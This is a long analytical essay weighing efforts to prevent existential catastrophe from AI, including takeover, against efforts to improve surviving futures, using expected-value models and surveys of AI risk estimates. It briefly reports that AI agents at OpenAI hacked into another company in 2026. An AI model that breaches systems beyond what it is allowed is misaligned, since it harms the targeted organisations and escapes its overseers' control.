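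A planner may still have reason to work on badly run worlds. Removing all 38 points of risk from the badly run state would gain 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.01 = 0.0019, exactly as much as removing all 2 points from the well-run state. An effort that removes the same number of points in either state does 19 times as much good in the well-run one, but an effort that removes the same fraction of the risk does equal good in both. Reckless developers may be neglecting precautions that take little effort, so the first few points of risk could be much easier to remove in the badly run state.

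The example also assumes that a badly run world stays bad. Suppose that, if it survives, it has an even chance of recovering and becoming as good as the well-run one. Its future is then worth 10 per cent. The overall average becomes 14.5 per cent and the value given an averted catastrophe is about 10.5 per cent, so the naive estimate is too high by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 5. The size of the correction therefore depends on how soon lock-in happens. Today's bad government will probably spoil the long-term future too if AI makes the present distribution of power permanent within decades, but it may hardly matter if nothing becomes permanent for a thousand years.

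A matching formula applies to work that improves surviving futures. Such work is worth more in worlds that are more likely to survive, but this makes less difference here. Survival is 98 per cent likely in the well-run state and 62 per cent likely in the badly run one, so adding the same value to the future is only about 1.6 times as useful in the well-run state. MacAskill and Trammell also see no strong reason to expect a lower chance of survival in the worlds where such work succeeds. Pessimists should be more careful about differences in survival chances, since survival might be 90 per cent likely in one of their worlds and 1 per cent likely in another.

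Forethought also gives an example in which the worlds a strategy saves are better than average. Nobody knows how capable AI could become on a given amount of computation with the best possible algorithms. If the limit is very high, AI may become dangerous very quickly, which makes takeover more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also produce more value with the same computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithms are equally likely to be highly efficient or not. If they are, the risk of takeover is 30 per cent and survival is worth 40. Otherwise, the risk is 10 per cent and survival is worth 10. Survival is worth 25 on average, but 32.5 on average in worlds where somebody averted a takeover, because those worlds are more likely to have highly efficient algorithms. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument from bad government is stronger, because they aren't sure how closely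 algorithmic efficiency is linked to either risk or value, but they call the question debatable.

Alignment research also saves only worlds where alignment is too hard for developers to manage without extra research, but not so hard that the research won't help. In those worlds, as one of Trammell's commenters notes, somebody would have built misaligned AI without the research. It matters a great deal there who is leading AI development and whether they will use the research, so the commenter suggests combining it with efforts to build leading coalitions of safety-minded research teams. A planner who scored the two kinds of work separately, by how much each reduced risk, could miss most of the benefit of doing both.

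### How long a saved world lasts

The value of surviving this century also depends on what happens in later ones. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starts from a simple model due to Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has value v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

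v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, this comes to only 4v, and at 0.1 per cent it comes to 999v.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive it, this century adds v and the later ones add v(1 − r) ÷ r, which together make v ÷ r. The gain is therefore

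f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

If the risk is the same in every century, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. At 20 per cent there is ten times as much risk to remove, but the people saved can expect a future only a tenth as long. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, or v. If a strategy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent.

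This greatly reduces Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 10⁸ lives. His assumption of a billion people at a time for a billion years means about a billion lives per century. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹, or about 50 lives. Thorstad points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that Bostrom's estimate concerns the total risk over the billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million.

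The same paper shows that ignoring other dangers can make a strategy look much more cost-effective than it is. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had estimated that spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes would, on their most favourable figures, save a year of life for about 13 cents. Once Thorstad allows for a total existential risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to $50, because many of the people saved from pandemics would soon die of something else.

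The covariance formula applies here as well, since dangerous worlds tend to be short-lived. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 20 per cent. After surviving this century, a world is worth 100v in the safer case and 5v in the more dangerous one. Removing all of this century's risk is worth v in either case (1 per cent of 100v or 20 per cent of 5v), so it is worth v overall. Multiplying the average risk of 10.5 per cent by the average value of 52.5v would give about 5.5v, which is too high because it ignores the negative covariance between risk and value.

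Thorstad considers several assumptions that could still make reducing risk highly valuable. If each century is better than the one before, because people spread through space or live better lives, survival is worth more. He sets the value of the nth century from now at n, n² or n³ times v, and calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
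|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth helps optimists much more than pessimists, because a civilisation that faces a 20 per cent risk every century probably won't survive to reach the later, more valuable ones. Lowering the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. With a 20 per cent risk per century, cutting that risk by a tenth in every century is worth about 0.56v, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45v.

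However, a constant risk in later centuries lowers the value of surviving this century and the value of improving the future in the same proportion, so it does not favour improving the future over surviving. It mainly strengthens the case for benefits that arrive soon and for strategies that make later centuries safer.

### The time of perils

Many people who worry about existential risk don't expect it to stay high. On the time-of-perils hypothesis, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, and risk will fall to a low level if it survives. Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century after that. Once the danger is over, the future is worth v(1 − s) ÷ s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk helps humanity reach that safe future only if it also survives the other N −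 1 dangerous centuries, so the gain is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s) ÷ s

The term before the plus sign is the value of the extra dangerous centuries. It can't exceed v, so nearly all the value of a large gain comes from the safe future. Thorstad gives these values for removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
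|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Reducing risk is therefore enormously valuable only if the danger is brief and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

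Thorstad's general conclusion that pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it doesn't hold when the dangerous period is short, because only pessimism about later centuries weakens the case. If the period ends with this century, the formula simplifies to f × v × r ÷ s, so doubling the present risk doubles the value of removing a given fraction of it. If it lasts longer, for N centuries, the factor r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ rises until r reaches 1 ÷ N and then falls. With five dangerous centuries, reducing risk is therefore most valuable when the risk is about 20 per cent per century.

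Uncertainty about later risk also makes the expected future longer. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent per century, civilisation's expected lifespan is about 100 centuries in the first case and 10,000 in the second, an average of about 5,000. Using the average risk of roughly 0.5 per cent would give only about 200 centuries. A modest chance of near-perfect safety can therefore account for most of the expected value.

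Thorstad doubts that any such safety is coming. New technology created the present danger, and future technology will be more powerful. He examines three reasons for optimism. Ord and Sagan hope humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how that would make extinction thousands of times less likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, when the main worries are technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens, and it assumes societies will spend the best possible amount on safety. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A misaligned superintelligence that controlled Earth would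 be unlikely to spare a colony on Mars.

### Whether aligned AI would make later centuries safe

These objections leave out one of the main reasons people concerned about AI expect the danger to end, which is that AI itself might end it. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a note, where he says AI could perhaps put civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks, but he doesn't assess it. So his case against the time of perils is incomplete on the point that matters most to AI strategy.

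*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) sets out what this idea requires. Aligned AI would have to deal with all other existential risks and stop anybody from building misaligned AI. It would have to stay aligned indefinitely and out of the hands of people who would misuse it. And no unforeseen danger could destroy humanity first. Each of these conditions could fail. Even very capable AI might not be able to prevent wars between great powers, and it could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. Stopping misuse might require more surveillance than people will accept. Developers may also have to make AI less capable to keep it aligned, which would make it worse at handling other risks.

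If each of these five conditions were 75 per cent likely and independent of the others, there would be about a 24 per cent chance that all five hold. Bernard lists 18 premises, including some about ethics and the quality of future lives. On the same assumptions, there would be a 0.56 per cent chance that all 18 hold. He warns against taking this figure seriously, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. For example, an AI that can prevent engineered pandemics can probably also stop somebody from building a misaligned rival. Still, he thinks it is reasonable to give the full argument a low probability.

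Even a small chance that aligned AI brings safety may account for most of a strategy's expected value. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and a strategy removes a tenth of it. If aligned AI then lowers the risk to 0.1 per cent per century, the strategy is worth 20v. If the risk stays at 20 per cent, it is worth 0.1v. With only a 1 per cent chance that aligned AI brings safety, the expected gain is about 0.3v, and two thirds of it comes from that 1 per cent. Whether such an unlikely possibility should decide a planner's priorities depends on whether she should maximise expected value, and Bernard notes that some decision theories imply it should not.

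The answer also depends on whether the risk from AI is one-time or continuing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs the gains from transformative AI against the risk of extinction. If the whole risk comes at the moment of an AI takeover, the planner accepts the technology only when the risk is below 0.28 per cent. If the risk continues and grows with consumption per person, the planner never accepts the technology.

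AI strategies differ greatly in how much risk they leave for later centuries. Suppose a permanent ban on advanced AI removed all risk from AI but left other dangers unchanged. Ord's estimates for this century, which Bernard cites, include about 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 3 per cent for unforeseen risks from human activity. With a 6 per cent risk in every century, the future would be worth about 16v. If aligned AI would lower later risk to 0.1 per cent per century, a world that survived this century with aligned AI would be worth 1,000v, so building AI would be better than the ban even if it had only a 2 per cent chance of reaching that world. This extreme result depends on the ban being permanent and on humanity having no other way to become safe. A temporary halt that gave researchers time to solve alignment would still allow humanity to build aligned AI later.

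Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today could still be reducing risk millions of years from now. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could enforce lock-in, which suggests that AGI would make this feasible. If so, the same technology could also make a bad regime permanent.

The official choosing between a permanent authority and shared control has to weigh both effects. Suppose the authority lowers later risk to 0.1 per cent per century but makes every century only 60 per cent as good as it would be under shared control. If humanity survives this century, its future under the authority is worth 600v. If shared control leaves a risk of 1 per cent in every century, humanity's future is worth only 100v, and the authority is far better. But if the countries and companies that share control lower the risk to 0.1 per cent after two more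 centuries, humanity's future is worth about 980v. Leaving aside the authority's small advantage this century, the official should prefer shared control if she thinks the chance of their doing so is more than about 57 per cent.

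## Estimating what survival and better futures each leave to gain

A planner who cares about both survival and the quality of surviving futures can better divide her effort between them if she knows how far each falls short of its maximum. If humanity will probably survive but waste most of what it could achieve, there is more to gain from improving surviving futures than from reducing risk. MacAskill and Trammell's model quantifies this comparison by approximating the expected value of the future as Surviving (S) times Flourishing (F).

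### What the model simplifies

The Forethought paper that presents the model makes several simplifications to reach S × F. It ignores everything that happens before 2100, because longtermists think nearly all value lies later. For the same reason, it gives roughly no value to a future in which humanity survives this century but not the later ones. It also assumes that F is positive, so that survival is worth having, and that the risk in later centuries is fixed. MacAskill thinks that dropping the assumption of fixed risk would strengthen the case for work on F, because actions that make later centuries safer are probably more like work on F than like efforts to prevent a catastrophe now.

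The model counts only futures with near-zero value as catastrophes, so some AI takeovers and human coups count as survival with a low F, as do futures with astronomical suffering. MacAskill and Trammell concede that this is unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them but found that boundary too blurry, and they think some people should be trying to improve futures in which humans lose control. A low estimate of F may therefore partly reflect outcomes that most people would call AI risk.

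The benchmark for F, the 99.99th percentile of a planner's own distribution, also affects the estimate. Two planners might agree about every likely future, but one might think this extreme future is ten times as good as the other does. She would then put F at 1 per cent if the other put it at 10 per cent. She would report a far larger problem, even though both expect the same future and would gain the same amount from any given action.

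### How the size of the gap depends on the way of measuring it

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model with S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent. Removing 1 per cent of existential risk lowers it from 20 to 19.8 per cent, which adds 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002 to expected value. Removing 1 per cent of the shortfall in F raises F from 10 to 10.9 per cent, which adds 0.8 × 0.009 = 0.0072, or 36 times as much. The ratio is the same for solving each problem completely, which would add 0.02 for survival and 0.72 for flourishing.

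In general, the ratio is the odds of survival multiplied by the odds against flourishing:

Ratio = S ÷ (1 − S) × (1 − F) ÷ F

With the illustrative numbers, this is 4 × 9, or 36. If a planner instead compares raising S and F by one percentage point each, raising S gains 0.01 × F and raising F gains 0.01 × S, so the gain from raising F is S ÷ F, or 8, times as large.

| S | F | Gain from removing 1% of the risk | Gain from removing 1% of the shortfall in F | Ratio | Ratio for one point each |
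|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 | 99 |

In the published table, both gains in the last row are 100 times too large, but the ratio is right. The rows for 65, 95 and 99 per cent survival cover the range that MacAskill and Trammell find reasonable. They lean towards the higher end and settle on a ratio of around 100.

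The two methods diverge most in the last row because only one percentage point of risk remains there. One per cent of that risk is a hundredth of a point, while 1 per cent of the shortfall in F is almost a whole point. The figure of 9,801 comes from comparing a tiny improvement in survival with an improvement in flourishing 99 times as large.

Either ratio shows where money would do the most good only if the two changes it compares take equal effort. Suppose $1 billion could either cut existential risk from 20 to 18 per cent or raise F from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Spending it on survival gains 0.002, and spending it on flourishing gains 0.004, twice as much. The money moves F by only a quarter as many points as it moves risk, so the ratio of 8 becomes 2. It removes a tenth of the risk but only a 180th of the shortfall in F, a share 18 times smaller, so the ratio of 36 also becomes 2. MacAskill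 and Trammell prefer the proportional version because it fits a standard framework that multiplies a problem's scale by its neglectedness and its tractability, where tractability means the share of the remaining problem that extra effort solves. Either version works as long as the estimate of tractability uses the same units.

Both ratios equal 1 when S equals F. With F at 10 per cent, survival is therefore the larger problem only if existential risk exceeds 90 per cent.

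Aliens could widen the gap. Suppose humanity's future would be worth 0.1 on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, but aliens would use half of the same resources if humanity weren't there. Forethought's simple model assumes that the two civilisations would evenly split any resources both wanted, and use them equally well. Humanity's contribution would then fall by 0.025, as would the contribution in the best feasible future. F drops to 0.075 ÷ 0.975, or 7.7 per cent, and the ratio rises from 36 to 48.

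### Recent estimates of the risk from AI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses so quickly that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Without either assumption, the median estimates by 2100 are 5 per cent for experts and 2.4 per cent for superforecasters, according to a Bloomberg article that insider.gr republished in Greek.

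A catastrophe of this kind need not be existential, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people. An AI takeover could also be existential without killing that many. Catastrophe may be much more likely than extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. If the same proportions held for AI, the experts' 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe would imply a 1.5 per cent chance of extinction, but an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity may be more likely than a war or a pandemic to kill everyone.

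A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers came closer to asking about existential catastrophe, with one version of its question covering extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered that version, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper's respondents were the audience at an event at Harvard, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. They had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered a slightly differently worded question, so the gap is weak evidence that expert opinion has changed.

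Individual researchers have also published estimates, usually without a shared definition or method. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade, as the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports. This was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and he considers the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent was not unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

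Some estimates are higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an interview in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent, apparently without giving a date. It also cites a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). The same review warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, so these people aren't all estimating the same thing.

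The next table treats each figure as if it were the total existential risk and recomputes the ratio of flourishing to survival.

| Estimate | Risk | Ratio if F = 10% | Ratio if F = 50% | Ratio for one point each, F = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2026 (median) | 2.4% | 366 | 41 | 9.8 |
| Experts, 2026 (median) | 5% | 171 | 19 | 9.5 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | 10% | 81 | 9 | 9.0 |
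| The same, catastrophes from any cause | 15% | 51 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | 16.2% | 47 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Irving | 50% | 9 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Williams, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% | 3.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky (at least) | 95% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The ratio in the third column falls by a factor of almost eight between the superforecasters and the AI researchers, while the ratio for one point each hardly changes. The exact risk estimate therefore matters much less than it seems to for someone who puts the risk below about 20 per cent, unless she has a reason to think in terms of shares of the remaining risk.

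The estimate of F matters at least as much, and there is less evidence for it. MacAskill's figure of below 10 per cent comes from arguments about how narrow the target is and whether people will converge on it, not from a panel of forecasters. Raising F to 50 per cent divides every proportional ratio by nine. One question in the 2026 survey bears indirectly on F. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would lower F mainly if those regimes lasted long enough for AI to make them permanent.

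### Neglect and tractability

MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, measured by the money and labour that go into each, adjusted for quality. Most people want to stay alive, so they should demand more protection as they recognise the danger. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Few people care nearly as much about who gets the resources of other solar systems.

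Events since the paper appeared in August 2025 fit this prediction. In the summer of 2026, several hundred AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company, and by September policymakers from Washington to Sacramento were racing to impose new guardrails, according to the L.A. Times. Insider.gr reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both spoken of slowing down. But people's wish to survive also makes survival easier to work on, because a campaigner only has to show them that the danger is real. To improve flourishing, she may have to make them care about something new, or even give something up. For example, people might refuse to give AI systems any welfare rights because refusing suits them, even if those rights would be good in the long term.

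MacAskill and Trammell say their case is most likely to fail on tractability. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but the obvious measures on AI rights or space governance need regulation, often in many countries at once. Some of these questions will arise only after AI has greatly accelerated research, when far more AI labour will be available and early work may be irrelevant. The work may also come too late. AI safety took many years to become an established field, and MacAskill and Trammell think new areas of flourishing work look better if AGI is at least three years away.

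MacAskill and Trammell also give reasons for optimism. If each doubling of effort solves 10 per cent of a typical problem, each doubling would solve 1 per cent of a problem ten times less tractable, and solving a tenth of that problem would take about 1,000 times the present effort. Few problems with any plausible line of attack seem that hard. AI safety looked intractable a decade ago, and they admit that their scepticism about it turned out to be wrong. People can also start on early versions of later problems, such as which values to give present AI systems, or who may mine asteroids. The history of AI safety is encouraging, but it is one case, and people remember it because the field grew.

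They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, which would roughly cancel its greater neglectedness. Flourishing would then be a far higher priority because of the ratio of 100 from scale, but they conclude only that the two are at least in the same ballpark. Their caution seems justified, because factors this uncertain may not cancel. If flourishing is 10 times as neglected but 100 times less tractable, its priority falls by a factor of 10. With S at 65 per cent and F at 50 per cent, survival is then about five times as high a priority.

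### When the outcome may already be settled

Suppose a campaigner thinks a bill before a city council has a 50% chance of passing. If the councillors are undecided, lobbying a few of them could change the result. If the mayor has already taken a position and the councillors will follow it, lobbying will achieve little, and the 50% estimate reflects only the campaigner's ignorance of the mayor's position.

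Flourishing might be like the second vote. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which Fin Moorhouse wrote using a model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato, works out how much this should lower a planner's hopes. Let p be the true chance of a good outcome by default, meaning the share of many near-identical copies of today's civilisation that would reach it. In the hidden-difficulty model,

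p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(B + αE))

where E is extra effort, B sets the chance without that effort, and α is how strongly effort acts. Each unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever they were before. Doubling odds of 1 to 1 raises a probability from 50 to 67 per cent, but doubling odds of 1 to 1,000 raises it by only a tenth of a percentage point. The movability of the outcome, the amount by which a small unit of effort raises p, is α × p × (1 − p).

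A planner doesn't know p, so she has to average p × (1 − p) over the values it might have. If m is the mean of her estimate, the average works out as

Expected movability = α × [m × (1 − m) − variance of p]

If she knows that p is 0.5, the part in square brackets is 0.25. Now suppose she has almost no idea what p is. Moorhouse starts from the Jeffreys prior, a U-shaped distribution that puts more weight near 0 and 1 than an even spread does. An even spread from 0 to 1 would make a chance below 1 in 10,000 a thousand times less plausible than a chance between 45 and 55 per cent. The Jeffreys prior also has a mean of 0.5, but its variance is 0.125, so expected movability falls to 0.125, half of what it was when she knew p. If she were sure that p was either 0 or 1, with equal odds, the variance would be 0.25, so expected movability would be zero and nothing she did could help.

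In his own estimate for flourishing, Moorhouse puts most of the weight close to zero, about 10 per cent between 0.1 and 0.95, and a little near 1. He starts with all civilisations at roughly this stage of technology, then narrows the question to those that look just like ours. Narrowing it leaves him with somewhat more weight on middling chances, because our civilisation seems to be neither heading for a rigid world government nor especially wise and cooperative. It could instead have made the outcome look more settled, since some of the uncertainty was about which kind of civilisation we live in. His wide uncertainty lowers the expected movability of flourishing by about 60 per cent, compared with being certain of the mean. If the mean were 10 per cent, that would reduce m × (1 − m) from 0.09 to 0.036.

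Survival may be settled in advance too, but Moorhouse thinks people know more about it. Nuclear near misses suggest survival isn't guaranteed. It probably isn't hopeless either, because humanity could plausibly survive if technology stopped advancing. The penalty for survival is therefore smaller, and working on survival looks about twice as good relative to flourishing as it did before.

The model also allows a different comparison, which assumes that effort acts equally strongly on the odds of survival and of flourishing, and that there is no hidden difficulty. The gain from flourishing is then (1 − F) ÷ (1 − S) times the gain from survival. At 80 per cent survival and 10 per cent flourishing, this ratio is 4.5, far below 36, and the twofold shift towards survival reduces it to about 2.3. With the experts' 5 per cent risk, it would be 18 before the shift and 9 after. These figures treat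 F as the chance of a mostly great future, as Moorhouse does, although in the SF model it is an average value.

All of this depends on α, which varies enormously between problems and which nobody has measured for flourishing or survival. The formula no longer holds if α also varies with p. For instance, the penalty would be smaller if effort had more effect in worlds where flourishing is unlikely by default. Movability already accounts for neglectedness, because the first people to work on a problem tend to shift it most, so multiplying it by a separate neglectedness factor would count neglectedness twice.

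A reader of *Is flourishing predetermined?*, a summary of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that possible futures fall into more distinct levels than the model suggests. Humanity might stay on Earth for a billion years, build collectors around the sun, settle one galaxy or settle many, and the total number of lives could differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. In a model with a single threshold for flourishing, moving up between two levels below the threshold doesn't count as a gain, even if it multiplies the value of the future many times over.

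Moorhouse is wary of drawing large conclusions because survival and flourishing are very abstract categories, and he would pay most attention to how promising particular projects are. He also finds the penalty surprisingly small, since a factor of two matters little when the other estimates are uncertain by factors of ten or more. He draws two general lessons. The first is to prefer problems whose difficulty is well understood. The second is that someone working on one of two factors that multiply should act as if the other will turn out well, which agrees with the covariance argument in the previous section.

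### When survival is unlikely

For anyone who puts existential risk at 90 per cent or more, the ratios above are already close to 1 or below it. A defender of flourishing work could still reply that the best futures may be hundreds of times better than middling ones, so a large enough improvement would justify ignoring survival. But F is an average over surviving worlds, and if few worlds survive, the surviving ones are unlikely to resemble the world the pessimist expects.

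Surviving worlds are then strange. Perhaps terrorists destroyed the data centres and halted AI development, a small group used AI to seize power, or civilisation collapsed and lost most of its knowledge. Earlier economic trends and political habits may be a poor guide to what follows such an event. The pessimist might also need to revise her moral views. Suppose she suspects that humans are special in some way that makes human-level machines impossible and also makes animals matter less. If survival is likely only where such machines are impossible, she should give animals less weight when planning for surviving worlds than she does now.

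The pessimist's surviving worlds are also strange in different ways. Suppose she expects AI to cause extinction if governments behave about as sensibly as usual. Humanity might survive because governments were unexpectedly foolish and started a nuclear war over something minor, which stopped AI development. Or it might survive because they were unexpectedly sane and acted on early warnings. Suppose also that a policy shifting power from AI companies to governments would make the surviving future 10 per cent better if governments are sane and 10 per cent worse if they are foolish. If 60 per cent of surviving worlds have sane governments and the two kinds are otherwise equally valuable, the policy raises F by 2 per cent. If only 40 per cent do, it lowers F by 2 per cent. The pessimist therefore has to know which unlikely event is more likely to save humanity before she can tell whether the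 policy helps, while an optimist can mostly plan for ordinary governments.

The upheaval that saves humanity may also undo earlier work on flourishing. Even a carefully drafted law on AI rights is unlikely to survive a nuclear war or a coup. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 90 per cent and F at 10 per cent, so that survival and flourishing offer equal gains if effort acts equally strongly on the odds of each. If three quarters of surviving worlds follow an upheaval that erases the pessimist's work on flourishing, that work is worth a quarter as much as work on survival.

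Low odds of survival don't always have these effects. If survival depended only on the random starting settings of a single AI system, with a 1 per cent chance of a safe result, the surviving worlds would be ordinary apart from that luck. But most reasons for pessimism concern how companies and governments behave, so survival would require that behaviour to change. The pessimist's best options for improving the future are therefore things that would last through that change, such as widely shared knowledge about how to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

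## Counting delay and the interests of people now alive

If each further year of safety research makes advanced AI a little less likely to cause a catastrophe, a planner who wants only to minimise the risk from AI should keep waiting, even if the yearly reduction shrinks to a thousandth of a percentage point. A planner maximising expected value would also count the losses from delay: people die whom advanced AI might have saved, other dangers continue, and any benefits arrive later. How much these losses matter depends on whose welfare counts and on whether benefits count for less when they come later.

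### What a year of delay costs

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population each year. Suppose that advanced AI, if it doesn't kill everyone, would soon end most deaths from disease and ageing. This is a large assumption, since nobody knows whether the necessary treatments are possible or how quickly they would reach everyone. But if it is true, people who live to see a successful launch can expect extremely long lives, and the chance of being one of them matters most to people now alive.

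If developers launch now at 20 per cent risk, that chance is 80 per cent. If they wait a year, she has a 99.25 per cent chance of living until the launch. With r as the new level of risk, the two options are equally good when

0.9925 × (1 − r) = 0.80

This gives a risk of 19.4 per cent, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. At 90 per cent risk, a cut of less than 0.08 points would be enough, because most of the people who die during the delay would have died in the launch anyway.

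On the long-term view, those deaths are a tiny part of the total, and the main harm from delay is longer exposure to other dangers. Suppose these dangers come to 6 per cent per century, as in the earlier example of a permanent ban, and that aligned AI would remove them. A year's delay then reduces the expected future by about 0.06 per cent, and a cut in AI risk of 0.05 percentage points justifies it. Without other dangers, the only loss is that people settle space a year later, and Bostrom's 2003 comparison of safety and speed implies that a cut of a ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough.

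| What the planner counts | Main cost of a year's delay | Cut needed from 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| One person with a 10% chance of dying this year | Her own death | 8.9 points |
| All welfare, discounted at 3% a year | Benefits arrive later | 2.4 points |
| Everyone now alive | 0.75% of them die | 0.6 points |
| The long-term future, with 6% other risk per century | Exposure to other dangers | 0.05 points |
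| The long-term future, with no other risk | Later settlement of space | 0.0000001 points |

The second row uses a pure discount rate, which makes welfare count for less only because it comes later. At 3 per cent a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 5 per cent as much as welfare today. The far future then counts for almost nothing, which largely removes the main reason for treating existential catastrophes as far worse than other disasters. The figure of 2.4 points assumes that life after a successful launch would be far better than life now. If it would be no better, people lose nothing by waiting, and discounting becomes a reason for delay.

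On the long-term view, how well the proxy works therefore depends largely on which risks it includes. A planner who minimises the risk from AI alone waits too long, because she ignores other dangers. If she minimises total existential risk, she stops waiting when another year would add as much danger from elsewhere as it removes from AI, which is nearly the right time as long as K stays the same. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two kinds of risk and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a technique that cut the risk from 30 to 15 per cent might persuade a selfish actor to launch immediately, when a more careful group could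 have launched later at 5 per cent.

But a delay may also change K. A delay that lowers the risk from 20 to 19.4 per cent is harmful on the long-term view if it also makes surviving futures more than 0.74 per cent worse. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could do this. It might drive development to less cooperative states, or into military programmes if governments exempt national security. Enforcing a pause worldwide might require a control apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism.

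### How long present people should want to wait

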